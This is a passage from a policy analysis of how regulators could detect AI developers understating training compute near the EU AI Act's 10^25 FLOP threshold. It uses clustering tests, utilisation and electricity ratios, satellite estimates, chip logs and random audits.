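The technical documentation is the best of these. Article 91 of the Act lets the Commission demand it, as Mondaq explains, so the AI Office could collect totals from developers on both sides of 10²⁵. National authorities could not run the test, because they get only the order of magnitude, which is too coarse to show which side of the threshold a model is on. Researchers could not repeat the test, because the documentation is confidential.

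### How many models a test would need

The sign test is the simplest option. Suppose ten models lie in a narrow band around a threshold, and each is equally likely to be above or below it. The chance that eight or more are below is 5.5%, and the chance that nine or more are below is 1.1%. So at least nine of the ten would have to be below the threshold for the result to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

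A small sample can also miss real avoidance. If half of the developers who would have landed just above the threshold landed just below it instead, 75% of the models in the band would be below it. The last column gives the chance that the test would detect that shift.

| Models in the band | Models that must be below | Chance of that by luck | Chance of detecting the avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|
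| 5 | 5 | 3.1% | 24% |
| 10 | 9 | 1.1% | 24% |
| 20 | 15 | 2.1% | 62% |
| 50 | 32 | 3.2% | 97% |

With ten models, the test would miss this much avoidance about three times out of four.

Equal odds are only an approximation, since smaller models are more common than larger ones. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counts at least 324 models that probably took more than 10²³ FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 Epoch had identified 33 at or above 10²⁵. The count therefore fell about tenfold while compute rose a hundredfold. If the decline is steady between those points, an honestly reported model within 10% of the EU threshold has a 54% chance of being below it, which is close enough to even. Within 30% of the threshold, the chance is 61%. At least nine out of ten such models would then be below the threshold by luck 5.5% of the time, so all ten would have to be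 below it to meet a 5% significance cutoff.

Given the same steady decline and 33 models above the threshold, roughly three models should lie within 10% of it and roughly ten within 30%.

### What Epoch AI's data contain

Epoch AI could give a training compute figure for 25 of the 33 models on its list. It included the other eight, such as OpenAI's o1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, because of their performance and their developers' resources.

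| Estimated training compute, FLOP | Models |
|---|---|
| 1 to 2 × 10²⁵ | 9 |
| 2 to 4 × 10²⁵ | 10 |
| 4 to 8 × 10²⁵ | 4 |
| Over 8 × 10²⁵ | 2 |

There is no gap just above 10²⁵. Five of the nine models in the first row have estimates of 1.0 or 1.1 × 10²⁵, a small cluster on the side of the threshold where developers have more duties.

Some of the clustering comes from how the figures were made. The US start-up Inflection AI announced a training total of 10²⁵ operations for Inflection-2, a round number exactly on the threshold. For Inflection-2.5, it said only that it had used 40% of the compute of OpenAI's GPT-4. On Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, that comes to 8.4 × 10²⁴, below the threshold. Epoch AI recorded 1.0 × 10²⁵ because it assumed that Inflection-2.5, the better model, had taken at least as much compute as Inflection-2. For Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral, the estimate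 of 1.1 × 10²⁵ comes from the cost of training and a cloud provider's rental prices.

There is less data on models below the threshold. Epoch AI counts 22 models that it believes were trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP, but it cannot confidently rule out that they exceeded that amount. For some, the margin of error crosses the threshold, and for others Epoch had too little information to make an estimate. An analyst cannot tell from these figures how many of the 22 are within 10% of the threshold, and so cannot run a sign test there.

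By mid-2025, there was almost no data to test for clustering at 10²⁶. The first model Epoch AI placed above that level was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025. Five models on Epoch AI's list have estimates within a factor of two of 10²⁶, but none is within 10%. The closest model above 10²⁶ is Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10²⁶, and Epoch AI thinks its true total is probably between 5 × 10²⁵ and 2 × 10²⁶.

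The number of models near the threshold should grow. Epoch AI's median projection is about 30 models above 10²⁶ by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030, when its conservative case is 61 and its aggressive case is 528. If the number of models falls with rising compute around 10²⁶ as it did around 10²⁵, about three would lie within 10% of the threshold in 2027 and about 24 in 2030. A sign test could work by then if someone had accurate compute figures.

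### How estimates smear a cluster

Accuracy is the harder problem. Epoch AI's *Estimation* grades figures as "confident", "likely" or "speculative". In 90% of cases, the true value should be within a factor of 3 of a confident estimate, 10 of a likely one and 31 of a speculative one. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, even confident estimates are typically off by about a factor of two.

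Suppose 100 developers all stopped at exactly 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP and Epoch AI made a confident estimate for each. Only about six of the estimates would fall between 9 × 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP. The estimates would form a broad hump, with about 53 below the 10²⁵ threshold and 47 above it. A sign test would need about 1,800 models to have an 80% chance of telling that split from an even one.

When developers publish too little for a direct calculation, Epoch AI infers compute from scores on standard tests. It checked this method on models whose compute it knew, and the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Training Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but the method estimated 1.5 × 10²⁵, which wrongly put it above the EU threshold.

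An analyst could drop the estimates and keep only the totals that developers published. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, which uses Epoch AI's data, separates the two kinds. Dropping the estimates would remove most of the error, but also most of the sample, because Inflection-2 is the only one of the 33 models whose total Epoch AI's list describes as directly reported. A developer that was hiding something would also probably not publish its total.

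Epoch AI records pre-training compute, including that of any base model, and enters fine-tuning separately, whereas the legal total in the EU also includes fine-tuning and the generation of private synthetic data. Even if Epoch AI's estimate were perfect, a model at 9 × 10²⁴ in its database could be well over 10²⁵ by the Commission's count. Analysts of the HFC-23 plants did not have this problem, because the monitoring reports contained the same tonnages that determined the credits.

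The AI Office would have the right quantity but not an exact one, since developers may report a total that is accurate to within 30%. When rounded to two significant figures, totals come in steps of 1% just below the threshold (9.7, 9.8, 9.9 × 10²⁴) and 10% just above it (1.0, 1.1, 1.2 × 10²⁵). A report of 1.0 × 10²⁵ could mean anything from 9.95 × 10²⁴ to 1.05 × 10²⁵, so the office couldn't tell which side of the threshold the model was on. To look for clustering, it would need a band at least 30% wide on each side, which would have contained about ten models in mid-2025.

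### Innocent reasons for a cluster

If an analyst did find a cluster, it would not have to come from misreporting or even from the law.

Training totals can cluster near 10²⁵ FLOP without any gaming, because developers buy chips in round numbers and plan training in whole weeks. For example, 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips running for four weeks at 40% utilisation perform 9.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Companies with similar funding also rent similar amounts of chip time, which can bring their totals close together. A developer may also round its total to 10²⁵ when describing it loosely, which puts the reported figure on the threshold even if the logged total is different.

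Lowering costs is a weaker explanation for clustering. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* argues that developers have reasons to reduce compute even without regulation, because it costs them money. This would reduce compute across the board, but saving money gives a developer no reason to stop at 9.9 × 10²⁴. Similarly, the waste ratios of the HFC-23 plants fell a long way and then stopped at the cut-off, which left the question of why they stopped there.

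Developers may also have lawfully kept their models small to suit the rule, in which case every figure in the cluster would be true.

An analyst could narrow these explanations down by repeating the count at values with no legal meaning, such as 5 × 10²⁴ or 2 × 10²⁵, where round budgets and chip orders should also produce clusters. The EU threshold dates from 2023, so a cluster of models trained earlier could not be a response to it. The analyst could also count separately the models that developers never offered in the EU. Each comparison further divides an already small sample.

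### Who is still near 10²⁵

The largest developers' training runs passed the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP some time ago. Epoch AI puts the largest run it knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 50 times the threshold. It also estimates that compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, compute grows 50-fold in about two and a half years. A company training at Grok 4's scale would have to leave 98% of its compute out of its report to get under the threshold.

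The threshold matters more to smaller developers and to companies that modify another company's model. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model generally takes on the duties of its provider if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. Figures could also cluster at this second limit. Like the waste ratio, it is a ratio, so a modifier cannot calculate it exactly without knowing the original developer's total.

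Public data cover these groups worst. Of the 324 models above 10²³ FLOP, only 156 met Epoch AI's notability criteria, which include heavy use, many citations and record performance. Epoch AI counts a model and its later fine-tuned versions as one, and it has no data on unannounced models. It expects to know about the largest models but may miss smaller ones.

### The dispute over how developers respond

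Writers on AI policy have argued about gaming mostly from incentives, since nobody appears to have published a clustering test. Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, wrote the best-known critique, *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). It argues that thresholds are likely to fail because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* predicts that they could give developers an incentive to game the number "rather than meaningfully address risks". Cohere also wrote that existing models were unlikely to meet the current thresholds. That was plausible for the 10²⁶ threshold, but Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, from 2023, used about twice the EU's threshold of 10²⁵.

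In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended thresholds as an initial filter for choosing which models to examine more closely, not as a measure of how dangerous a model is. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* makes a similar case, pointing out that the most advanced language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute. That is also a reason to doubt that leading developers would avoid a threshold, because a smaller training run usually means a weaker model.

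The disagreement about gaming depends partly on what happens to a developer that crosses the threshold. If the only consequence is a notice and some tests, staying below the threshold saves little and may greatly reduce the model's performance. The EU imposes a set of lasting duties at 10²⁵ FLOP, so a small developer with a model near that threshold has more to gain from staying below it. Heim and Koessler's filter would probably produce less clustering than the EU's rule, even if both used the same threshold.

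Later work has mostly accepted the idea of a filter while examining its weaknesses more closely. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) argue that unclear accounting rules create loopholes, and propose seven principles for closing them. Their aims include reducing gaming and avoiding rules that discourage developers from reducing risks. For example, a developer near the threshold might do less safety work if it counted toward the total.

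*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) also favours using compute thresholds only as an easy first filter, if at all. It says the methods for measuring compute are fairly authoritative, but warns that training compute should not be used alone and that thresholds may need very frequent updates as algorithms improve. Each update would interrupt a clustering test, because developers would no longer have a reason to stay below the old threshold and the analyst would have to start counting again at the new one.

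The newest objection is that developers are shifting compute from training to inference, meaning running the finished model, where extra computation can produce better answers. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that every existing threshold regime applies to training compute and none attaches duties to inference. A model could therefore become more capable while its training total stayed the same, and its developer would have reported that total correctly.

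## Checking reported compute against chips, time and electricity

A clustering test needs dozens of models with accurate totals, but an analyst can apply a ratio test to a single one. For training compute, utilisation can do the job that the waste ratio did at the HFC-23 plants. If a developer reports its training compute C, its number of chips N and the length of the run L, a checker can look up the chip's peak rate H and rearrange the Commission's hardware formula:

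U = C ÷ (N × L × H)

Suppose a run takes 10²⁵ FLOP on chips that peak at 10¹⁵ operations a second, about the rate of an Nvidia H100. At 40% utilisation the run needs 6.9 million chip-hours, or 10,000 chips for 29 days. Epoch AI estimates that 100,000 H100s need 139 MW of IT power, which covers servers and networking but not cooling. That is 1.39 kW per chip, so the run uses up to 9.7 GWh. The table shows what a checker would calculate from an accurate report and from four that understate the run in different ways.

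| What the developer reports | Compute, FLOP | Chip-hours | Electricity | Implied utilisation | Implied power per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The true figures | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | 6.9 million | 9.7 GWh | 40% | 1.4 kW |
| Compute a tenth lower | 9.0 × 10²⁴ | 6.9 million | 9.7 GWh | 36% | 1.4 kW |
| A third of the compute | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 6.9 million | 9.7 GWh | 13% | 1.4 kW |
| A third of the compute and chip-hours | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 2.3 million | 9.7 GWh | 40% | 4.2 kW |
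| A third of everything | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 2.3 million | 3.2 GWh | 40% | 1.4 kW |

Utilisation of 36% looks normal, but 13% looks odd. In the fourth row the utilisation is fine, but each chip would have to draw three times the power it was designed for. The last row passes both checks even though two thirds of the run is missing, because shrinking every figure in proportion leaves the ratios unchanged.

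### How much honest runs differ

Whether 13% is odd depends on what honest developers achieve. Several recent training reports give measured figures: *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering dangerous material out of training data; *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025); *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025); *EngGPT2* (2026); and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the company Reflection. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) quotes the range for Meta's Llama 3.1.

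| Model | Chips | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| *Deep Ignorance* models | H100 | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 | H100 | 38–43% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2,048 H800 | 39% or 44%, depending on the counting rule |
| Pangu Ultra MoE | about 6,000 Ascend | 30% |
| EngGPT2, pre-training | A100 | 21% on average, 31% at best |
| EngGPT2, long-context training | A100 | 14% |
| EngGPT2, post-training | A100 | under 10% |
| Beam, pre-training | 6,144 B300 | 21% when steady, 18% on average |
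| Beam, training on longer texts | B300 | 13.7%, then 7.7% |

The 50% that the Commission assumed in its worked examples is near the top of this table. Trade press figures for whole companies are similar to the Llama range. Wccftech's *xAI Is Reportedly Using Just 11% of Its 550,000 NVIDIA GPUs* gives 35–45% as typical, with Meta at up to 43% and Google at up to 46%.

Beam's 18% also leaves out time lost during the run. Pre-training lasted 21.9 days, but only 77% of that time went into steps kept in the final model. The rest went mostly to crashes, restarts and repeated work, with 1.7 days going to other uses of the cluster. Multiplying the two percentages gives about 14% of the chips' peak over the whole run.

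A checker could get almost the same figure from Beam's design. The model has 501 billion parameters but uses only 23.4 billion on each token, and Reflection trained it on 23.8 trillion tokens. Using the active parameters, the formula 6 × P × D gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At their peak, the chips could have performed 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 21.9 days, which implies a utilisation of 13%. This matches the suspicious figure in the example, but nothing suggests that Reflection misreported anything. The two figures for Beam's total agree to within 10%, which is better evidence of honest reporting than a utilisation of 40% would be.

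A low ratio is a reason to ask questions, starting with what kind of model the developer trained. An implied 13% would still be strange for a dense model on H100s if nobody could point to crashes or idle time.

The more important failure is that this test can't catch the small understatements that would benefit developers most. A developer with a true total of 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP could appear below the EU threshold by reporting 9.9 × 10²⁴. If its real utilisation was 40%, the implied utilisation would fall to 30%, which matches Pangu Ultra MoE's.

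### Why utilisation is a looser check than the waste ratio

The reaction that makes HFC-23 was the same in 2010 as in 2000, so an old range of waste ratios was still useful. No fixed process like this determines chip utilisation, and its definition also varies.

One problem is how to count the operations. A language model compares each token only with the tokens before it, so half of the full grid of comparisons is unnecessary, but some software counts the whole grid anyway. For the same DeepSeek-V3 run, counting the whole grid gives 43.7% and counting only the necessary half gives 38.9%. A developer whose total is 1.05 × 10²⁵ FLOP with the whole grid could report about 9.4 × 10²⁴ with the half, without changing the training.

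Number formats cause a bigger discrepancy. Chips can store numbers in 16 bits, or in 8 or 4 for faster but less precise arithmetic. The H100's 989 trillion operations a second is its 16-bit peak. Its 8-bit peak is about twice that, so a run that achieves 40% of the 16-bit peak achieves only about 20% of the 8-bit peak. The European Commission counts all operations equally, whatever their precision, but its formula still needs the peak rate for a particular format. A developer that measured 20% against the 8-bit peak and then multiplied by the 16-bit peak would report about half its actual total, perhaps by mistake. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) explains that utilisation measured against the 16-bit peak can exceed 100% in 4-bit training.

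Model size matters too. *Neurograf v1* (2026) describes a family of Romanian language models in five sizes, all trained on the same four H100s. The smallest model reached 12%, the middle ones reached 48–52%, and the largest fell well below that range.

The total also depends on which work is included. After pre-training, Reflection ran a reinforcement learning campaign on 10,500 chips for four weeks. If all of them ran throughout, that is 7.1 million chip-hours, more than twice the 3.2 million for pre-training. Reflection gives utilisation figures for the earlier stages but not for this one, and the model could be on either side of the threshold depending on that figure. At 10% utilisation, reinforcement learning would add 5.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, bringing the total for the two stages to 9.1 × 10²⁴. At 12%, the total would be just over 10²⁵. Neither total is an estimate of what Reflection used. EngGPT2's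 post-training ran at under 10% utilisation, which makes the 10% case plausible, but it was a much smaller run.

The counting rules don't settle this either. In reinforcement learning, many chips generate attempts at a task, and others update the model from the results. The attempts contribute to the model's abilities, so the Commission's general rule seems to include them. On some tasks, Reflection also ran a separate judge model to reject attempts that had passed the automatic checks. The Commission's exception for helper models covers training them, but its list of examples doesn't mention running them.

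Finally, the chips in one building may be working for several competing developers in the same week, whereas a chemical plant's reactor made one product for one owner. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to use all the capacity of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis that Elon Musk's company SpaceX owns. measuredai, in *xAI's Colossus Cluster*, describes a lease of about 110,000 chips to Google from October 2026, and reports that the software company Cursor trained a model on the neighbouring Colossus 2.

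### Electricity as a second check

Electricity use could help check reported compute because a meter records it without any information about the model. But developers' published energy figures often don't come from a meter.

The Swiss open model Apertus is a good public test case. *Apertus* (2025) gives a total of 6.74 × 10²⁴ FLOP for training the 70-billion-parameter version on 15 trillion tokens. The formula 6 × P × D, where P is parameters and D is training tokens, gives 6.3 × 10²⁴, only 7% lower. The main run took about 6 million chip-hours, which the developers call an underestimate because it leaves out failures and downtime. They think a realistic repeat would take 4,096 chips about 90 days, or 8.8 million chip-hours. If the chips peak at around 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, the implied utilisation is 31% for 6 million chip-hours and 21% for 8.8 million.

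Electricity use should show which is closer. But Apertus's developers calculated their figure of 5 GWh by assuming that each chip module drew 560 watts for the 90 days, so dividing it by their chip-hours only returns the 560 watts. They used the same method for the successor, *Apertus 1.5* (2026), and got 1.1 GWh for about 2 million logged chip-hours. The whole project was allocated 9 million chip-hours, or about 5 GWh, so the energy total varies more than fourfold depending on how much of the project is counted.

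EU law may allow this kind of calculation. Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains in *Energy and resource efficiency* that a developer that doesn't know its model's energy consumption can base the figure on the computational resources used. If the developer has understated its compute, the energy figure derived from it will be too low by the same proportion. The filing will look like the last row of the first table without the developer having to falsify the energy figure.

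The compute total can be circular in the same way. EngGPT2's developers calculated theirs by multiplying average throughput by chip-hours, so dividing the total by chip-hours gives back the throughput they used. The ratio test therefore needs a compute total calculated from the model's design, a separate count of chip-hours, and metered electricity.

Metered electricity is a better check on how many chips ran and for how long than on how many operations they performed. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026) finds that utilisation, the share of a chip's peak arithmetic achieved, is a reliable guide to power only in some conditions, because in memory-bound work that share drops while the chip stays busy moving data between memory and processor.

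The Commission has ordered a study of how to measure AI energy use, which could lead to a common method. Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement* describes the study as part of the groundwork for the AI Act's energy goals and a possible energy label. According to Enlit, the consultation asked about data including FLOP and their precision, power draw, chip models and whether developers measure electricity in software or hardware. A rule requiring meter readings would make the energy entry useful for checking compute as well.

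### The same developer with and without a motive

Comparing one developer's compute figures across situations where it has different reasons to misstate them is the equivalent of comparing months with and without credits at projects 151 and 1105.

This comparison is more precise than a test against the whole industry. *Deep Ignorance* reports an average of 558 trillion operations a second per chip across all its training runs, with a standard deviation of 1.86 trillion, or 0.3%. With so little variation, a drop from 40% to 36% would stand out. However, these were similar runs on the same type of chip. Beam's performance varied more even within one run, as the share of time spent productively rose from 73% to 92% after engineers fixed a batch of faults.

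A change in the rules would give the cleanest comparison, as it did in Russia. If the Commission raised the EU threshold, a developer at 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP would no longer have a reason to under-report. A checker could then see whether the utilisation implied by its reports jumped for the same chips and the same kind of model. The AI Office could also compare figures during the transition period, because developers that released models before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to meet their new duties. It could check the compute figures they had published voluntarily against those in their documentation.

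Developers also describe the same hardware to different audiences. Colossus 2 is the best-documented case:

| Audience | What the audience received |
|---|---|
| The public | A post by Musk in January 2026 calling it the first gigawatt training cluster |
| Investors | A share prospectus giving about 110,000 GB200 chips and 210 MW for the first phase |
| The local utility | Requests still unsettled in May 2025, with options from 260 MW to 1.1 GW |
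| The Mississippi environmental regulator | A permit for 41 permanent generators totalling about 1.2 GW |

Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reported that satellite images showed only about 350 MW of cooling at the time of Musk's post. Cooling estimates can be off by a factor of two, but even 700 MW is well short of a gigawatt. By contrast, Epoch AI found the prospectus's first-phase figures consistent with the cooling equipment visible in October 2025. A plausible reason for the difference is that securities law punishes false statements to investors more readily than boasts on social media.

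The utility and permit figures describe plans, not installed equipment. Cleanview, which tracks energy projects, counted about 59 turbines at the site in mid-May 2026, with some 1.3 GW of capacity, and none of the 41 permanent generators was in place. Figures given to two audiences may therefore differ only because one audience asked about the following year.

None of these comparisons involves the compute for a particular model. For that, a regulator would need the developer to disclose:

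- the type and number of chips, and all the chip-hours, including restarts and steps that the developer later discarded;
- the peak rate and number format behind any utilisation figure;
- the tokens processed and the parameters active on each token, separately for each stage of training;
- electricity use, and whether it came from a meter or a calculation;
- other jobs that shared the chips;
- everything the developer left out of the total.

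The Commission's standard form already covers part of this list, and its guidelines tell developers to document their assumptions and the uncertainty in their estimates. Companies also keep records that they don't file. The Information reported that an internal xAI memo put the company's utilisation at around 11% on about 500,000 chips, so at least one large developer was tracking utilisation. A researcher at a rival told The Information that most of xAI's competitors found it hard to pass 40%.

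### Measuring from outside

For AI, the closest things to the atmospheric stations that measured HFC-23 are satellite images, power equipment and chip sales.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how to estimate compute from images. AI data centres produce so much heat that most need large outdoor cooling units. Analysts identify the type of unit, count the fans and look up how much heat such a unit can remove. From this they estimate the IT power, then divide it by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server and network equipment. They usually identify the chip type from records of who bought what and when.

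The actual cooling capacity could in principle be twice or half the estimate, but Epoch AI's model was almost exactly right in two cases where Epoch AI knew the true capacity, and its estimates were between 77% and 118% of the reference value in others. Epoch AI expects 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4. The comparisons somewhat overstate the model's accuracy, because Epoch AI adjusted it to fit the same reference data. Epoch AI has also made larger mistakes, such as misidentifying the type of cooling units at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin and calculating 1.5 GW, which was impossible for a building that size.

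Estimating the same quantity in independent ways reduces this risk. For Colossus 2 in June 2026, Epoch AI's *Satellite Explorer* gives about 850 MW based on the cooling equipment and 900 MW based on the turbines. But some published numbers are less independent than they look. The 239 MW of IT power listed for the site's first phase matches the prospectus's 210 MW multiplied by 1.14, the overhead Epoch AI normally adds.

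Images also don't show what the chips did. A site with 100,000 H100s can complete a 10²⁵ FLOP training run in less than three days at 40% utilisation. Images of a site that ran for a year would look the same whether the owner did one such run, fifty, or none. Outside measurements are most useful for setting an upper limit on compute. They can show that a company has a smaller cluster than it claims, or that a developer with 500 chips could not have done a run of that size in a year, but not that a developer with plenty of chips understated one run.

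Incomplete coverage also limits these checks. Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026 (range 30% to 79%). Some Amazon buildings hold tens of thousands of chips but have no visible cooling fans, and outsiders often don't know who rents a site. Chip sales are also hard to assign to particular developers, because the leading developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*.

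### Logs on the chips

An inspector who walks into a data centre learns little more than satellite images show, because computations leave no physical trace of their purpose. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) contrasts this with nuclear inspections, where the enrichment level of uranium shows what a plant is for.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a way for inspectors to check which training runs a developer used its chips for. A large model doesn't fit in one chip's memory, so each chip holds a piece of its parameters during training. The chip's built-in software would occasionally copy that piece and store a short digital fingerprint of it. Inspectors would later collect the fingerprints from a random sample of chips, and the developer would have to show which training run had produced them.

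Inspectors need to check only a sample of the chips. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips and hides a run on 5,000 of them. Each chip an inspector picks at random has a 5% chance of having taken part, so a sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one. If chips became four times as powerful and the same run needed only 1,250, the inspector would have to sample about 240 for the same chance. Shavit makes the general point that samples have to grow as chips and algorithms improve. Copying the parameters frequently also slows training, and the chip has to find them first, because different programs keep them in different parts of memory.

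*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) borrows a distinction from nuclear inspectors, who check whether a country's declarations are correct and whether they are complete. The utilisation test checks only correctness. A developer could declare nine runs accurately and omit a tenth, and only something like chip logs would reveal the omission.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests reducing the work by excluding data centres whose chips are too few or too weak for a large run, after inspectors have confirmed the count. A developer could get around this through distributed training, which links several small sites to do one large run. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) classifies verification mechanisms, including chip tracking and on-site inspections, and assesses their technical feasibility, but not the legal, commercial and sovereignty objections,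 which may be harder to overcome. Most of this literature is about treaties between states, so a regulator would have to adapt the ideas to a company's filing.

### When the developer knows the test

The refrigerant plants' early reports were revealing partly because the plants filed them before anyone had published an analysis of them. A developer that knows regulators will divide compute by chip-hours can report chip-hours that give 39%, and vary the figure slightly between models so that it isn't suspiciously steady. Once the test is public, dishonest filings will look ordinary, and odd ratios will increasingly come from honest developers with unusual models, such as Beam.

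People can also change what the chips do to improve the number. The blog post *xAI GPU Cluster Utilization Remains Low at 11%* (ypyl, 2026) summarises reporting by The Information that some teams reran finished tests to make their chips look busier. This is second-hand and unconfirmed, and the supposed motive was to look good inside the company. Campaigners suspected the chemical plants of the same sort of conduct, carrying out real activity in order to raise the measured amount.

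Unpredictable audits, like the unannounced visits in Gujarat, are harder to prepare for. A compute auditor could pick a model at random, then decide which records to request only after the developer has filed its report. These could include the job scheduler's logs for one week, the cloud provider's invoices, or the electricity bill. A developer that reported a false total would have to keep all of these records consistent with it, including those that other companies hold.

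The audits can be infrequent if the penalty is large enough to make up for it. If the Commission audited one model in ten and an audit found a false total 80% of the time, a small developer facing the €15 million maximum would have an expected fine of at most €1.2 million. A developer that expected to save more than this by staying under the threshold would still gain by cheating, if it cared only about the fine. Choosing some models at random and others because their ratios look odd would make careless cheats more likely to be caught, while careful ones would still risk an audit.

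The engineers in Gujarat could inspect a plant that was still running, but a training run may have ended months before an auditor arrives, and a developer can delete its logs. Regulators would have to require developers to keep the records for a set period, and ideally to give a third party a cryptographic hash of them during training, so that nobody could rewrite them later undetected.

Inspectors also have to use the powers they are given. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that the Chemical Weapons Convention allows "challenge inspections" of suspected violators, but that no government has ever carried one out. Random selection may avoid part of that problem, because an inspector who draws a developer's name from a list isn't accusing it of anything.
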